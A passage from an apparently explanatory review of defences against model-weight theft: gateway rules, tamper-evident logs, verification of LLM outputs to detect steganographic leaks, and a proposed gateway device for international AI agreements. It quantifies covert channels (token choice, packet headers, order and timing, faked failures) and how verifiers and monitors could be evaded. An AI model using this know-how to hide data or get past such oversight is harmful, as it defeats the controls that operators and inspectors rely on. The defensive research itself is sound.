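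The drawback for users is that auditors at the hundred-million-answer service would read 10,000 private conversations a day. The stored keys also put everyone else at risk. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists as an advantage that no court can make a provider hand over queries it can't read, and a provider that keeps the keys loses that advantage.

### One answer for each request

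An inference service should send an answer only when someone has asked for one. The gateway can enforce this without reading content. It gives each incoming request a number and records its sender and maximum answer length in a list of open requests. When a message arrives from inside, the gateway looks up its request number, sends the message only to the original sender, and closes the request. The gateway blocks any message that has no open request and raises an alarm.

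The rule has the same weakness as the formally proven limit on released answers, because an attacker who is also a customer can send more requests. If the attacker's accounts send 1 per cent of the requests to the service above, they receive a million answers a day, enough to extract 62.5 gigabytes in two weeks. With a limit of 1,000 requests per account per day, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts to receive that many answers, and the operator could look for those accounts in its identity records.

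AI agents fit the rule badly. One request may start hours of work during which the model sends search queries and commands to outside systems, so the cluster makes the requests and the outside systems answer. The gateway can limit each task, for example to 100 outgoing calls of at most 1 kilobyte each, and count every call against the original request. Security alerts and scheduled reports also leave without a request. They need a separate channel with a fixed format and a low cap, or they become the easiest way around the rule.

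### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

An intruder who takes over the gateway will want to delete the evidence, so the gateway's log needs to be tamper-evident. Thiergart and colleagues mention this kind of logging for the checks that confirm which code the AI chips are running.

A hash chain makes changes to a log visible. Each entry *eₙ* gets a hash *hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ*₋₁, *eₙ*), calculated from the entry and the hash before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash and all later ones no longer match. But an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 500 onwards, or cut off the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The operator therefore has to copy the latest hash to another system regularly. If this happens every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of entries unnoticed.

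It is safer to move the log entries themselves off the gateway immediately. A data diode can carry them to a log machine without giving an intruder on the gateway a way to alter entries that have already arrived. Numbering the entries reveals gaps, and a short signal every second distinguishes a quiet period from a broken or silenced sender. The log machine has to alert staff directly when the signal stops. It should be inside the secured area, because a fast diode leading outside would be an unmonitored exit.

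Gateway administrators shouldn't have accounts on the log machine, and log administrators shouldn't be able to change the gateway. Otherwise, one stolen password or one dishonest employee could be enough to steal data and erase the record of it. The two machines also need separate login systems, since an attacker who controls a shared one can create an account on either machine.

All these measures protect entries only after the gateway has written them. An intruder who controls the gateway can record a 5-megabyte transfer as 5 kilobytes, and the hash chain will preserve the false figure. The independent meter on the fibre can reveal the missing bytes, but if a false entry gives the right size but the wrong content, only a check outside the gateway can detect it.

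## Checking that outputs are what the model should have produced

A monitor at the gateway can measure an answer's length and flag odd text, but it can't verify that the model produced those words. At a large public service, the answers alone could carry out the model's weights. The cluster of 200,000 accelerators discussed earlier produces 400 million tokens a second at full load. If a compromised server could replace every token with an arbitrary one, each would carry about 17 bits, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in 20 minutes. The text would be gibberish, so a perplexity filter would catch it. But a fluent sentence can usually continue in several ways, and the server could encode data in its choice among them. At one bit per token, sending the weights would take about five and a half hours, and the text would still read normally.

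Output verification reduces this freedom. A trusted machine samples the answers and checks whether the model, given the same prompt and the same random numbers, would have written the same text. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg and four co-authors work out how to use this check against weight theft. They assume that the attacker controls everything the inference server sends and that an accomplice outside writes the prompts.

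### How a seed fixes the model's random choices

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens rarer when lowered. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities.

One way to pick a token is to lay the candidates' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. Suppose the candidates are "blue" (0.60), "grey" (0.30) and "clear" (0.10). "Blue" covers the line from 0 to 0.60, "grey" from 0.60 to 0.90, and "clear" the rest. If the software draws the random number 0.75, it picks "grey". The widely used inference program vLLM instead uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random amount *T* · *gᵢ* to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If *gᵢ* = −ln(−ln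 *uᵢ*), where *uᵢ* is a random number between 0 and 1, this method picks each token with the right probability.

Computers calculate such "random" numbers from the seed, so anyone who has the seed, the model and the prompt can repeat the draw. In the example, a verifier that recomputes the draw as 0.75 accepts only "grey". It rejects "blue", which was twice as likely and would easily have passed a perplexity filter.

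### Why honest machines sometimes disagree

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

An AI chip adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends partly on what else it is doing. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, which changes as requests arrive and finish. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example in which the batch size determines how a program splits up a sum. The same request can then produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. Using different chips or software adds further differences. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many parts, and a tiny difference can even change which parts are used.

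Most of these differences don't affect the text. If a second machine calculates a probability of 0.6003 for "blue" instead of 0.6000, a draw of 0.75 still gives "grey". The machines produce different words only if the draw falls between 0.6000 and 0.6003. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a branching tree. About 95 per cent of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and almost all the others had two. On their own server running Llama-3.1-8B, 99.8 per cent had only one, so much of the variation seems to come from conditions in a busy service.

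A verifier has to tolerate these honest differences, and an attacker can hide information in whatever the verifier tolerates.

### Scoring an answer

The server that passes answers to users records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and code. The verifier picks records at random and feeds each prompt and its recorded answer into the model together. A single pass, called prefill, gives the scores at every position. The verifier doesn't generate a new answer for comparison, because one harmless difference would cause the rest of the text to differ too. Prefill also typically processes three to ten times as many tokens per second as generating new text.

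For each token, the verifier estimates how likely an honest machine with ordinary rounding noise would have been to pick it with that seed. It also looks up the token's rank in the model's scores before the random numbers come in. Together these put the token in one of three classes:

| Class | Likelihood given the seed | Rank by raw score | Most information the token can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
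| Safe | Above the threshold | Any | log₂ of the number of tokens that would have passed |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Top 8 | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Lower | About 17 bits |

A safe token carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits if only one token would have passed, and 1 bit if two would have. Averaging the last column over many tokens gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever method the attacker uses to hide data. To leak more, the attacker has to send more tokens that the verifier flags.

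### What the experiments found

The researchers took 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and had four open models, with 3 to 30 billion weights, write up to 500 tokens for each. In the best-known result, for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical capacity, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower.

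The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result: 10⁻² (1 in 100) in the abstract and 10⁻² per cent (1 in 10,000) in the list of contributions. The abstract seems to be missing a percent sign, and Cankaya and colleagues also read the result as 1 in 10,000. The false-positive rate is the share of honest tokens that the verifier wrongly flags as dangerous. At 1 in 10,000, an honest answer of 1,000 tokens has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing at least one flagged token. The estimate is rough because the test used about 250,000 tokens per model, so that rate corresponds to only about 25 flagged tokens.

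The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who sends arbitrary tokens at 17 bits each, an attack that a simpler filter would already stop. Relative to an attacker who hides one bit per token in fluent text, the slowdown is about twelvefold.

The ceiling partly favours the attacker, because it assumes that the accomplice outside knows the seed and the model's probabilities. If the accomplice doesn't know the seed, and about 2 per cent of positions allow two tokens, the paper's simplified model gives roughly 0.02 bits per token. The paper also presents a bound that it says is tighter, but this gives 0.86 bits with the same figures, so its formula can't be right as printed. But the experiments used ordinary prompts, and an attacker who is also a customer could look for prompts that produce more near-ties between tokens. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much this would help. Prompts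 of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

Tests with simulated attackers suggest that the ceiling isn't extremely pessimistic. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, an attacker who knew the seed leaked 0.03 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B, about a third of the ceiling, and the monitor raised no alarm within 250 answers. On Qwen3-32B, a similar model with less numerical noise, the monitor caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every test stream, after a median of 85 answers. A threshold that suits one model may be useless for another, so a defender has to measure each model's noise on the servers that actually run it.

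### What DiFR adds

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) develops the same kind of check for customers who want to know whether a provider is running the model it advertises. The two papers share four authors, so neither independently confirms the other, but *DiFR* tests the effect of hardware more thoroughly. The researchers generated about a million tokens for each of nine configurations of three models.

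Their main score, Token-DiFR, measures how far the provider's token fell short of the verifier's preferred token when provider and verifier used the same random numbers. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched and so scored zero. With 300 tokens, the score almost perfectly distinguished honest output from that of a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens.

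For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers' standard score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when provider and verifier had the same chips and software. It no longer could when the researchers accepted honest output from two types of chip, A100 and H200. This gives a laboratory guarding its weights a reason to match its verifier closely to its production servers, but a flaw that lets an attacker into one may then let them into the other.

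DiFR also includes a faster check on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token. The server sends the verifier a compressed fingerprint of them, from which the verifier can detect 4-bit rounding in two tokens. An earlier method, *TOPLOC*, works similarly and needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues explain that these fingerprints are a poor defence against hidden data because they show only that the activations fit the text. A dishonest server can write any text and then calculate valid fingerprints for it. The fingerprints also have to stay inside the cluster because, at 8 bytes per token, they would give an attacker far more room to hide data than the answers do.

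### From a fraction of a bit to a whole model

Cankaya and colleagues calculate what the remaining freedom means for a large cluster. The theoretical capacity is about 17 bits per token, and 0.5 per cent of that is 0.085 bits, which they round up to 0.1. With 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the hidden channel carries

0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second

At 40 Mbit/s, an attacker could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in 2.3 days. The hidden data takes up no extra space, so a bandwidth cap that lets the answers through doesn't slow it down. This is a worst-case estimate, which assumes that every accelerator is busy and the attacker controls every answer. The table shows how the result changes with these assumptions. The last column is for an attacker who first compresses the model sixteenfold, to 62.5 gigabytes.

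| Case | Bits per token | Hidden rate | Time for 1 TB | Time for 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Cankaya and colleagues | 0.1 | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours |
| Without rounding up | 0.085 | 34 Mbit/s | 2.7 days | 4.1 hours |
| Cluster at 30 per cent load | 0.085 | 10 Mbit/s | 9.1 days | 14 hours |
| 30 per cent load, attacker controls a tenth of the output | 0.085 | 1 Mbit/s | 91 days | 5.7 days |
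| Service with 100 million 1,000-token answers a day | 0.085 | 98 kbit/s | 2.6 years | 59 days |
| Exactly repeatable output | 0 | 0 | No theft through the choice of tokens | No theft through the choice of tokens |

Load and compression affect how long theft takes much more than the rounding does. For the service with 100 million answers a day, verification makes stealing the full-size model very slow, but an attacker could still steal a compressed copy in only two months. For the cluster running at full capacity, verification alone isn't enough.

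Small secrets can still leak in every case but the last. At 0.085 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 3,000 tokens, or three ordinary answers. If the attacker already has a backup of the weights encrypted with that key, they can then decrypt the whole model.

### Removing the numerical noise

If inference were exactly repeatable, the verifier could reject any token that differed. The laboratory can remove much of the noise by using batch-invariant kernels, low-level programs on the chip that return the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* makes batch invariance a condition for accepting kernels written by language models.

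Even a perfectly repeatable kernel gives a different result if it gets different input from the rest of the system. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache, which stores earlier calculations, determine what data the kernels receive.

The main objection to deterministic inference has been that it is slow. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs repeatable output can force its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 per cent. A cut of that size would more than double the number of chips a service needs. The paper suggests that the slowdown may be why companies mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

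Newer systems may have lower overhead. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast kernels, which give a token the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch's shape is fixed. It controls the shape through scheduling and padding. Cankaya and colleagues also cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in April 2026 released deterministic kernels for its V4 model with "supposedly minimal performance overhead". Their caution is fair because the claim comes from the developer, but a frontier model in production is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration.

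Exact agreement normally requires the same hardware, kernels and batch on the server and the verifier. The server would have to log which requests it processed together, and the verifier would need identical chips or software that reproduces their results bit for bit. Cankaya and colleagues suggest having a separate device choose the token instead. The server sends it about 50 scores, and the device adds just enough noise to drown out the rounding differences before choosing. They estimate that this would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. A compromised server would still supply the scores, so somebody would have to check them.

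### How many answers to check

The number of answers the verifier has to check depends mainly on the share that contain hidden data, and hardly at all on total traffic. If that share is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1 per cent, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that 460 checks give a 99 per cent chance of including one. Since honest answers also contain mismatches, the verifier may want a hundred answers with hidden data before drawing a conclusion, which takes 12,460 checks. At the service with 100 million answers a day, that is about one answer in 8,000.

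An attacker could fill some answers with arbitrary tokens. If the verifier checks one answer in 10,000, it has a 99 per cent chance of having checked at least one of these by the time the attacker has sent 46,000 of them. Those answers hold about 99 megabytes, or 0.16 per cent of the compressed model. That is a small loss for a large model, but an attacker could steal an entire LoRA in the same amount of data.

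This reasoning applies only to attackers who exceed the verifier's tolerance. Checking more answers doesn't help against an attacker who stays within it, unless the monitor can combine weak evidence from many answers.

Checking a sample of answers takes little compute. For the full-load cluster, checking one answer in 10,000 means processing 40,000 tokens a second. If prefill is three to ten times as fast as generation, two to seven accelerators could do this, with some extra capacity to read the prompts. Checking every answer would take 20,000 to 67,000 accelerators.

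Real services also use shortcuts that neither research team tested, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any proposal that is likely enough, which gives an attacker more tokens to choose from. The 0.5 per cent figure may therefore not hold for a service that uses speculative decoding.

### Guarding the verifier, the log and the seed

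The verifier needs a copy of the weights, so it adds another place where someone could steal them. However, it needs to send out much less data. If it checks 10,000 answers a day and releases one bit for each, pass or fail, it sends out only 1.25 kilobytes a day. The laboratory can keep it almost completely disconnected and let it run slowly.

An attacker who controls the verifier can approve any output. To prevent this, Rinberg and colleagues suggest writing the verifier in simple code that rarely changes, running it in a trusted execution environment, or having separate teams run several verifiers on isolated machines. If an intruder is already in the network, the laboratory can go back to a version of the code from before the break-in. Simple code is probably the most useful of these measures, because a verifier doesn't need the constant performance tuning that makes production software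 hard to review.

The log must contain the answers that were sent. If the inference server wrote its own log, it could record the model's real answer and send a different one. A device on the outgoing path, outside the server's control, should therefore record each answer and sign a hash of the record. The server also must not be able to predict which records the verifier will check, or it could hide data only in the others.

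If a compromised server could choose the random seed, or retry until it got one that suited its purpose, it could leak information through answers that still pass verification. A trusted machine should therefore generate a long seed for each request and limit retries. Some APIs let customers set the seed so that they can repeat a result. Dropping this feature is safest, but a laboratory that wants to keep it can mix the customer's value with a secret key. Results then stay repeatable, but outsiders can't calculate the random numbers in advance.

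### When a check fails

A single mismatch shouldn't trigger an alarm, because 41 to 87 per cent of answers in the honest test data of *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* contained at least one, depending on the model. A single dangerous token is also weak evidence. The simpler rule in those tests raised an alarm at the first one, and it produced all the false alarms. It also missed every attacker who didn't know the seed, because their tokens all ranked near the top and counted only as suspicious. The e-process caught them after a median of 6 to 14 answers because it tests for mismatches where the two best tokens weren't close, which rounding noise rarely explains.

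The operator also has to decide how to group scores when adding them up. A compromised machine will have unusual scores across many customers, while an accomplice's account will have unusual scores across many machines if the accomplice uses only that account. Keeping totals by both machine and account takes little extra work, and comparing them helps the security team find the source.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing down the account or machine after a weak signal. If failures repeat, they would isolate the machine, examine its code and access logs, and contact the users involved. Bugs will turn out to be the cause of many alarms. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that for weeks kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, which a check of this kind would probably have exposed. An operator can therefore justify part of the cost as quality control.

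These checks all happen after the answer has left. A stricter option is to hold each answer until it passes and regenerate it if it fails. If one dangerous token counted as failure, the service would have to regenerate almost a tenth of its honest 1,000-token answers. It would also need enough capacity to verify all its traffic, and users couldn't read answers as the model writes them. Operators of a small research enclave could accept these drawbacks more easily than operators of a public chatbot.

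### Outputs other than text

The experiments covered only text, and other outputs can leave much more room for hidden data. A one-megapixel image has 3 million colour values. If rounding noise leaves the verifier unsure about one bit in every hundred values, the image could hide 30,000 bits, as much as about 350 verified answers of 1,000 tokens each. Audio and video raise the same problem on a larger scale. The operator could limit how many such files leave the cluster, or run the image generator outside the boundary if its weights are less valuable.

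Some APIs return the model's probabilities along with its text. The last digits of these probabilities vary even between uncompromised machines, so they can carry hidden data with every token. The laboratory should round the probabilities heavily or not send them.

When an AI agent calls an outside tool, the verifier can check the request like any other model output, as long as the log also includes everything the tool sent back. But to check the results of a program that the agent runs inside the cluster, the verifier has to run the program again, and a program that uses the current time or live data won't give the same results twice.

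Chip temperatures, timestamps and fan speeds don't come from a model, so they can't be checked by rerunning it. Cankaya and colleagues rely instead on rules that limit how much of this data may leave the cluster. They also consider how a compromised server could leak information by choosing when to break off an answer and blaming the hardware. They estimate that, at normal failure rates, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could signal about 1 kilobit a day this way. Sending the compressed model would take more than a million years, but sending a 256-bit key would take about five hours.

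## A gateway that an operator and an outside inspector can both check

Output verification inside a laboratory assumes that the operator is honest and wants to catch an intruder, but under an international agreement on AI, an inspector would suspect the operator. Suppose two rival states agree not to use any new model before it passes safety tests. Each wants to know that the other's data centres aren't running an untested model, but neither will let foreign inspectors read its model weights, training code or customers' messages.

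The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, says an ideal scheme would let one party verify that another is following the rules without either revealing its most important secrets. Inspection is a sensitive matter for an operator worried about theft, because the inspector's equipment has to sit where it can monitor all the data leaving the cluster.

### From taps between chips to a tap at the boundary

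Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's task into four questions. Were the declared models and outputs produced as the operator claims? Do they comply with the rules? Do the known data centres also do undeclared work? Are there any hidden data centres? The researchers propose six largely independent layers of evidence, including security features in chips, power sensors, whistleblower programmes and network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable.

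Operators could add some taps to chips they already own, a big advantage over waiting for new chips. However, Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially. The taps that Baker and colleagues describe mainly record data passing between AI chips, where the volume is enormous.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) introduced "digital perimeters", which commit an operator to a record of a cluster's traffic. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues built on this idea by proposing a "Secure Gateway Device". It intercepts traffic entering and leaving the cluster (north-south traffic), so it has much less data to process than taps between chips. It is meant to stop the operator from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the cluster, but it doesn't stop the work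 itself.

### Where the device sits

Cankaya and colleagues put their device between the data centre's internal network and its front-end gateway, where the encryption of internet traffic ends. The device therefore handles requests after they are decrypted and answers before they are encrypted.

Some data centres also encrypt traffic on their internal links. The device then records the encrypted data, and the operator keeps the session keys so that a closed facility can decrypt it later. An operator who chose those keys freely could hide information in them, so the researchers suggest that the two sides generate them jointly.

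The device would probably consist of many small units, perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips. The inspector would have to make sure that every cable leading out of the cluster passes through one of them.

### Rewriting the packet headers

When a server sends a customer part of an answer in a packet, the device has to deal with the header before it looks at the answer, because the sender can choose some of the header's fields and could hide data in them. One is the source port, a number that tells the other computer where to send replies. A machine opening a connection typically picks from 28,232 ports, so its choice can carry almost 15 bits. Each end of a TCP connection also picks a 32-bit initial sequence number, from which it counts the bytes it sends. At 1,000 new connections a second, one side's initial sequence numbers could carry 32 kbit/s, enough to send out the compressed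 62.5-gigabyte model in six months.

An active warden prevents this by overwriting the fields. The idea dates from the 1980s. Researchers built a software prototype in the early 2000s, and in 2020 another team built a warden from a reprogrammed network switch.

Padding bytes are easy to handle because the warden can set them to zero. Sequence numbers are harder because both ends of the connection have to agree on the count. If the warden changes a server's starting number from 1,000,000 to 3,500,000, it must add 2,500,000 to the sequence number of every later packet from that server. When the other computer acknowledges byte 3,500,900, the warden changes the number to 1,000,900 before passing the acknowledgement to the server. The warden keeps a similar record of ports and checks that a server replies from the port the request was sent to.

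These records take about 200 bytes of memory per connection. The 2020 switch could track 200,000 connections at once, which Cankaya and colleagues consider more than enough for a data centre's outside links. That seems optimistic for a very large service. At full load, the cluster of 200,000 accelerators discussed earlier would generate 8 million answers at once if each user received 50 tokens a second. The front-end gateway would have to bundle many answers into each connection, or the operator would have to divide the records among many wardens.

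### Random numbers that neither side controls

The warden has to replace the original sequence numbers. If it chose the new ones by a fixed rule, outsiders could predict them and hijack connections. Random numbers avoid this, but whoever supplied them could hide messages in them.

Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol. The operator and the inspector each supply a device that picks a number. Suppose the operator's device picks 1011 and the inspector's picks 0110. Each device first sends the other a commitment, such as a hash of its number combined with a long random string. This fixes the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers and strings, check them against the commitments and combine the numbers with XOR, giving 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side picks at random. Without commitments, the side that revealed second could choose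 its number to get whatever result it wanted.

The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, and the warden uses them strictly in order, so packets don't have to wait for a coin flip. Both devices have the list, so they can check that the warden put the right number in each field. Neither side should be able to read the list in advance, because an inspector who knew the next sequence numbers would have the information that the randomness is meant to hide.

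A device could also withhold its number after receiving the other side's, which would force a new draw. The agreement should require an investigation if this happens repeatedly.

### Releasing packets on a schedule

The operator could also hide information in the gaps between packets, or in properties of the light that an ordinary receiver ignores, such as its polarisation. The warden therefore buffers incoming packets and resends them as new signals on a fixed schedule, at the link's maximum speed.

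This adds 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay. A chatbot user would hardly notice, since the model takes about 30 milliseconds to generate each token. On a 100 Gbit/s link, a 100-millisecond buffer needs up to 1.25 gigabytes of memory.

### How a hash commits the operator to the data

The packet also goes to a hash processor, which calculates one hash for the contents of a group of packets. The hash goes to the inspector outside the data centre, while the data stays with the operator.

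A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, however much data it covers, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Once the inspector has the hash, the operator can't later pass off a more innocent version of the data as the original. Refusing to present the data counts as failing the check.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet contains one token. One answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The next hash begins with the remaining 40. The operator keeps an index of which prompts and answers belong to each hash.

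Months later, the inspector can pick the first hash and demand the data behind it. The operator sends the two prompts and answers to a closed facility, which rebuilds the 150 packets and compares their hash with the one on record. The facility then reruns the model to check whether it would have produced those answers. The inspector doesn't read the text and learns only the result of the check.

As with output verification, the inspector needs to check only a sample. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. But the checks would almost certainly miss a small result that an operator smuggled out only once.

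Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks also make hidden work unlikely, because the chips wouldn't have had time for it. This holds only if the declared work keeps the cluster busy. At 30 per cent load, most of its capacity is free for other work. Power sensors could help detect hidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including periods of training hidden within declared inference.

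### Letting each side watch the other's equipment

For the operator, the hash processor is the most dangerous part of the device. It belongs to the inspector, reads unencrypted data and has a link to the outside. Because hashes look like random data, a malicious processor could send pieces of the model instead.

The link that carries hashes to the inspector can have enough bandwidth to leak a model. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, sends 200 million packets a second if every token has its own packet. With one hash per packet, the inspector would receive 51 Gbit/s. A malicious processor could send out a 1-terabyte model over that link in less than three minutes. With one hash per 100 packets, sending the model would still take only 4.3 hours.

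The operator therefore places a passive optical splitter on the link to copy everything the processor sends. Since the operator has the original traffic, it can recalculate every hash and spot a false one. It should do this before the hashes leave, because checking an hour later could reveal a theft only after it was complete.

The hashes pass through a second timing device, which the operator controls. The device removes any information the processor might hide in their timing or in the light signal. The inspector puts another splitter after the device to check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes. Each side can therefore use its own electronics without trusting the other's.

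This matters because rivals may never agree on a chip they both trust. Cankaya writes in a later working paper for MIRI that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about his approach, explains that each side felt safe enough trusting its domestic chips.

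A splitter is much easier to inspect. The simplest type is made of glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. If a proper examination would destroy it, they can swap in a new one and take the old one to a laboratory. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent anyone from sending signals back through the copied link.

### Guessing the data behind a hash

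An inspector can't work backwards from a hash to the data, but can guess the data and check whether the hash matches. If each hash covers one token in a standard message, there are only about 200,000 possibilities, so the inspector could calculate all their hashes in advance and read every answer.

Longer pieces of text are much harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues consider an inspector with a specialised chip that calculates 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of Bitcoin-mining equipment. In a month, the inspector could try every sequence of three tokens, but not every sequence of four. Real text is more predictable, so if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, the inspector could recover sequences of up to six tokens.

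The researchers suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, which the model can generate in about 0.3 seconds. Alternatively, each hash could cover 100 packets, which would solve the problem without changing what users see.

An unpredictable timestamp in each message would also make guessing harder, but the operator could hide information in the timestamp's last digits. Removing such fields makes the traffic easier to verify but also makes its hashes easier to guess, so operators should keep the groups of packets large.

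### How much the two sides have to store

Cankaya and colleagues estimate a year's storage for the 100,000-accelerator cluster on the deliberately wasteful assumption that every token is sent in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of packaging, and every packet gets its own hash. The inspector would then have to store 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), and the operator 1,260 petabytes of text and packaging.

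The operator would need 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 per drive, they would cost about €22.5 million, which the researchers put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. This excludes servers, electricity and backup copies. Backups matter because an operator who loses the data to a disk failure can't answer the inspector's challenge.

Simple changes would greatly reduce these amounts. Keeping one hash per 100 packets would cut the inspector's share to 2 petabytes. If the operator stored tokens at 4 bytes each and reconstructed the packaging when needed, its answers would take up about 25 petabytes a year. The operator also has to keep prompts, which the researchers leave out because prompts are small next to the packaging. Without the packaging, prompts could take up much of the space.

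Such a large archive of customers' messages also adds to the privacy conflict described under boundary monitoring, so operators and inspectors should agree on when the operator may delete old records.

### What can still get out

The table compares four channels that remain after the warden rewrites the headers. The packet-order rate is a rough upper limit for a link with 1,000 connections, because Cankaya and colleagues say only that the channel's capacity could be very high. The times are for an uncompressed 1-terabyte model.

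| Channel | Highest estimated rate | Time for 1 TB | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets per window | 1.9 kbit/s per link | About 130 years | A fixed number per connection |
| Order of packets | About 620 Mbit/s per link | 3.6 hours | A fixed order of connections |
| Faked failures | About 1 kbit a day | More than 17 million years | Failure-rate checks and decoy failures |
| Choice of words in verified answers | 40 Mbit/s for the cluster | 2.3 days | Exactly repeatable output |

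The first estimate assumes that the warden releases packets every 10 milliseconds. A 100 Gbit/s link can carry 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in each 10-millisecond window. The operator can signal log₂ 625,000, or about 19 bits, per window by choosing how many packets to send. At 100 windows a second, that is about 1.9 kbit/s. This rate is very slow for moving model weights, but it could carry a 256-bit encryption key in less than a fifth of a second.

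At 200 bytes per token, the 200,000-accelerator cluster needs seven links of this size. Together, their packet counts could carry the 62.5-gigabyte compressed model in about 14 months.

Packet order can carry far more data because the operator controls all the connections. Ten packets from ten different connections can leave in 3,628,800 different orders, which can encode almost 22 bits. With 1,000 connections, each position in the stream can carry up to about 10 bits, and every window has 625,000 positions. To read the message, someone outside would have to observe the packet order on the shared link, but an operator who wants to smuggle data out may also control the equipment on that link.

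The warden can remove the signal in packet counts and ordering by giving every connection a fixed number of packets per window and sending the connections in a fixed order. The remaining signal is mainly in the opening and closing of connections.

It also wastes some bandwidth, because the warden presumably has to fill empty places with dummy packets. A user who receives 50 one-token packets a second needs a place in only half of the 100 windows, so on a separate connection half the packets would be dummies. Bundling users would reduce the waste.

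The failure estimate uses data from Meta, whose training run on 16,384 chips had 419 interruptions in 54 days. That is about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 96 a day for 200,000 chips. If an answer can break off after any of 8,000 tokens, the operator can convey 13 bits per failure by choosing where it breaks off, or about 1,250 bits a day. The operator may also be able to choose which answer fails. With 8 million answers in progress, that choice adds as much as 23 bits per failure and raises the total to about 3,500 bits a day.

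The inspector can look for unusually frequent failures, and the warden could add fake ones that outsiders can't distinguish from the operator's. This would make the signal harder to read but would also interrupt real customers' answers, so it only makes sense if leaking a few kilobits a day could do serious harm.

Whether a leak of a few kilobits matters depends on the rule the inspector is enforcing. That is too little data to contain a model, but enough to contain the answer to a military question that took a thousand chips a week to calculate. Cankaya and colleagues consider it futile to try to block every bit, and want other checks to detect the hidden calculation itself.

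The device also doesn't limit hidden information coming in, because prompts can contain almost anything. An operator could therefore send secret instructions to the cluster disguised as ordinary requests.

### A paper design

The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and acknowledge that it still needs testing. Their Python simulation ran at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 2,600 times slower than a single 100 Gbit/s link.

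This is weak evidence of how fast dedicated hardware can run. The 2020 warden handled 100 Gbit/s links, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve hashing circuits on a field-programmable gate array could process about 410 Gbit/s. That is more than the 100,000-accelerator cluster produces, which is about 320 Gbit/s even with all the packaging. The circuits would use about 13 per cent of a chip that costs around $4,000.

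It is less certain that the parts can work together securely. In the later working paper, MIRI says nobody has built an active warden into the circuits of such a chip. The design that lets each side check the other still needs engineering tests and attempts by independent experts to break it. One open problem is how to raise an alarm when the two sides' processors disagree, since a state attacker might block the alarm or use it to send information.

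Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, with one inference server, one gateway device and one verification server. It would be well worth building because it could measure the device's speed and how much information could still leak through its timing, though it would reveal little about guarding a large site.

The design works only if data cannot leave the cluster by any other path. Radio signals, power lines and changes in heat can all carry data. The operator would normally help look for such leaks, but here the operator may have created them. The inspector therefore needs lasting physical access to check cables and install sensors, and that access may be harder to negotiate than the gateway.

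### Later changes and criticism

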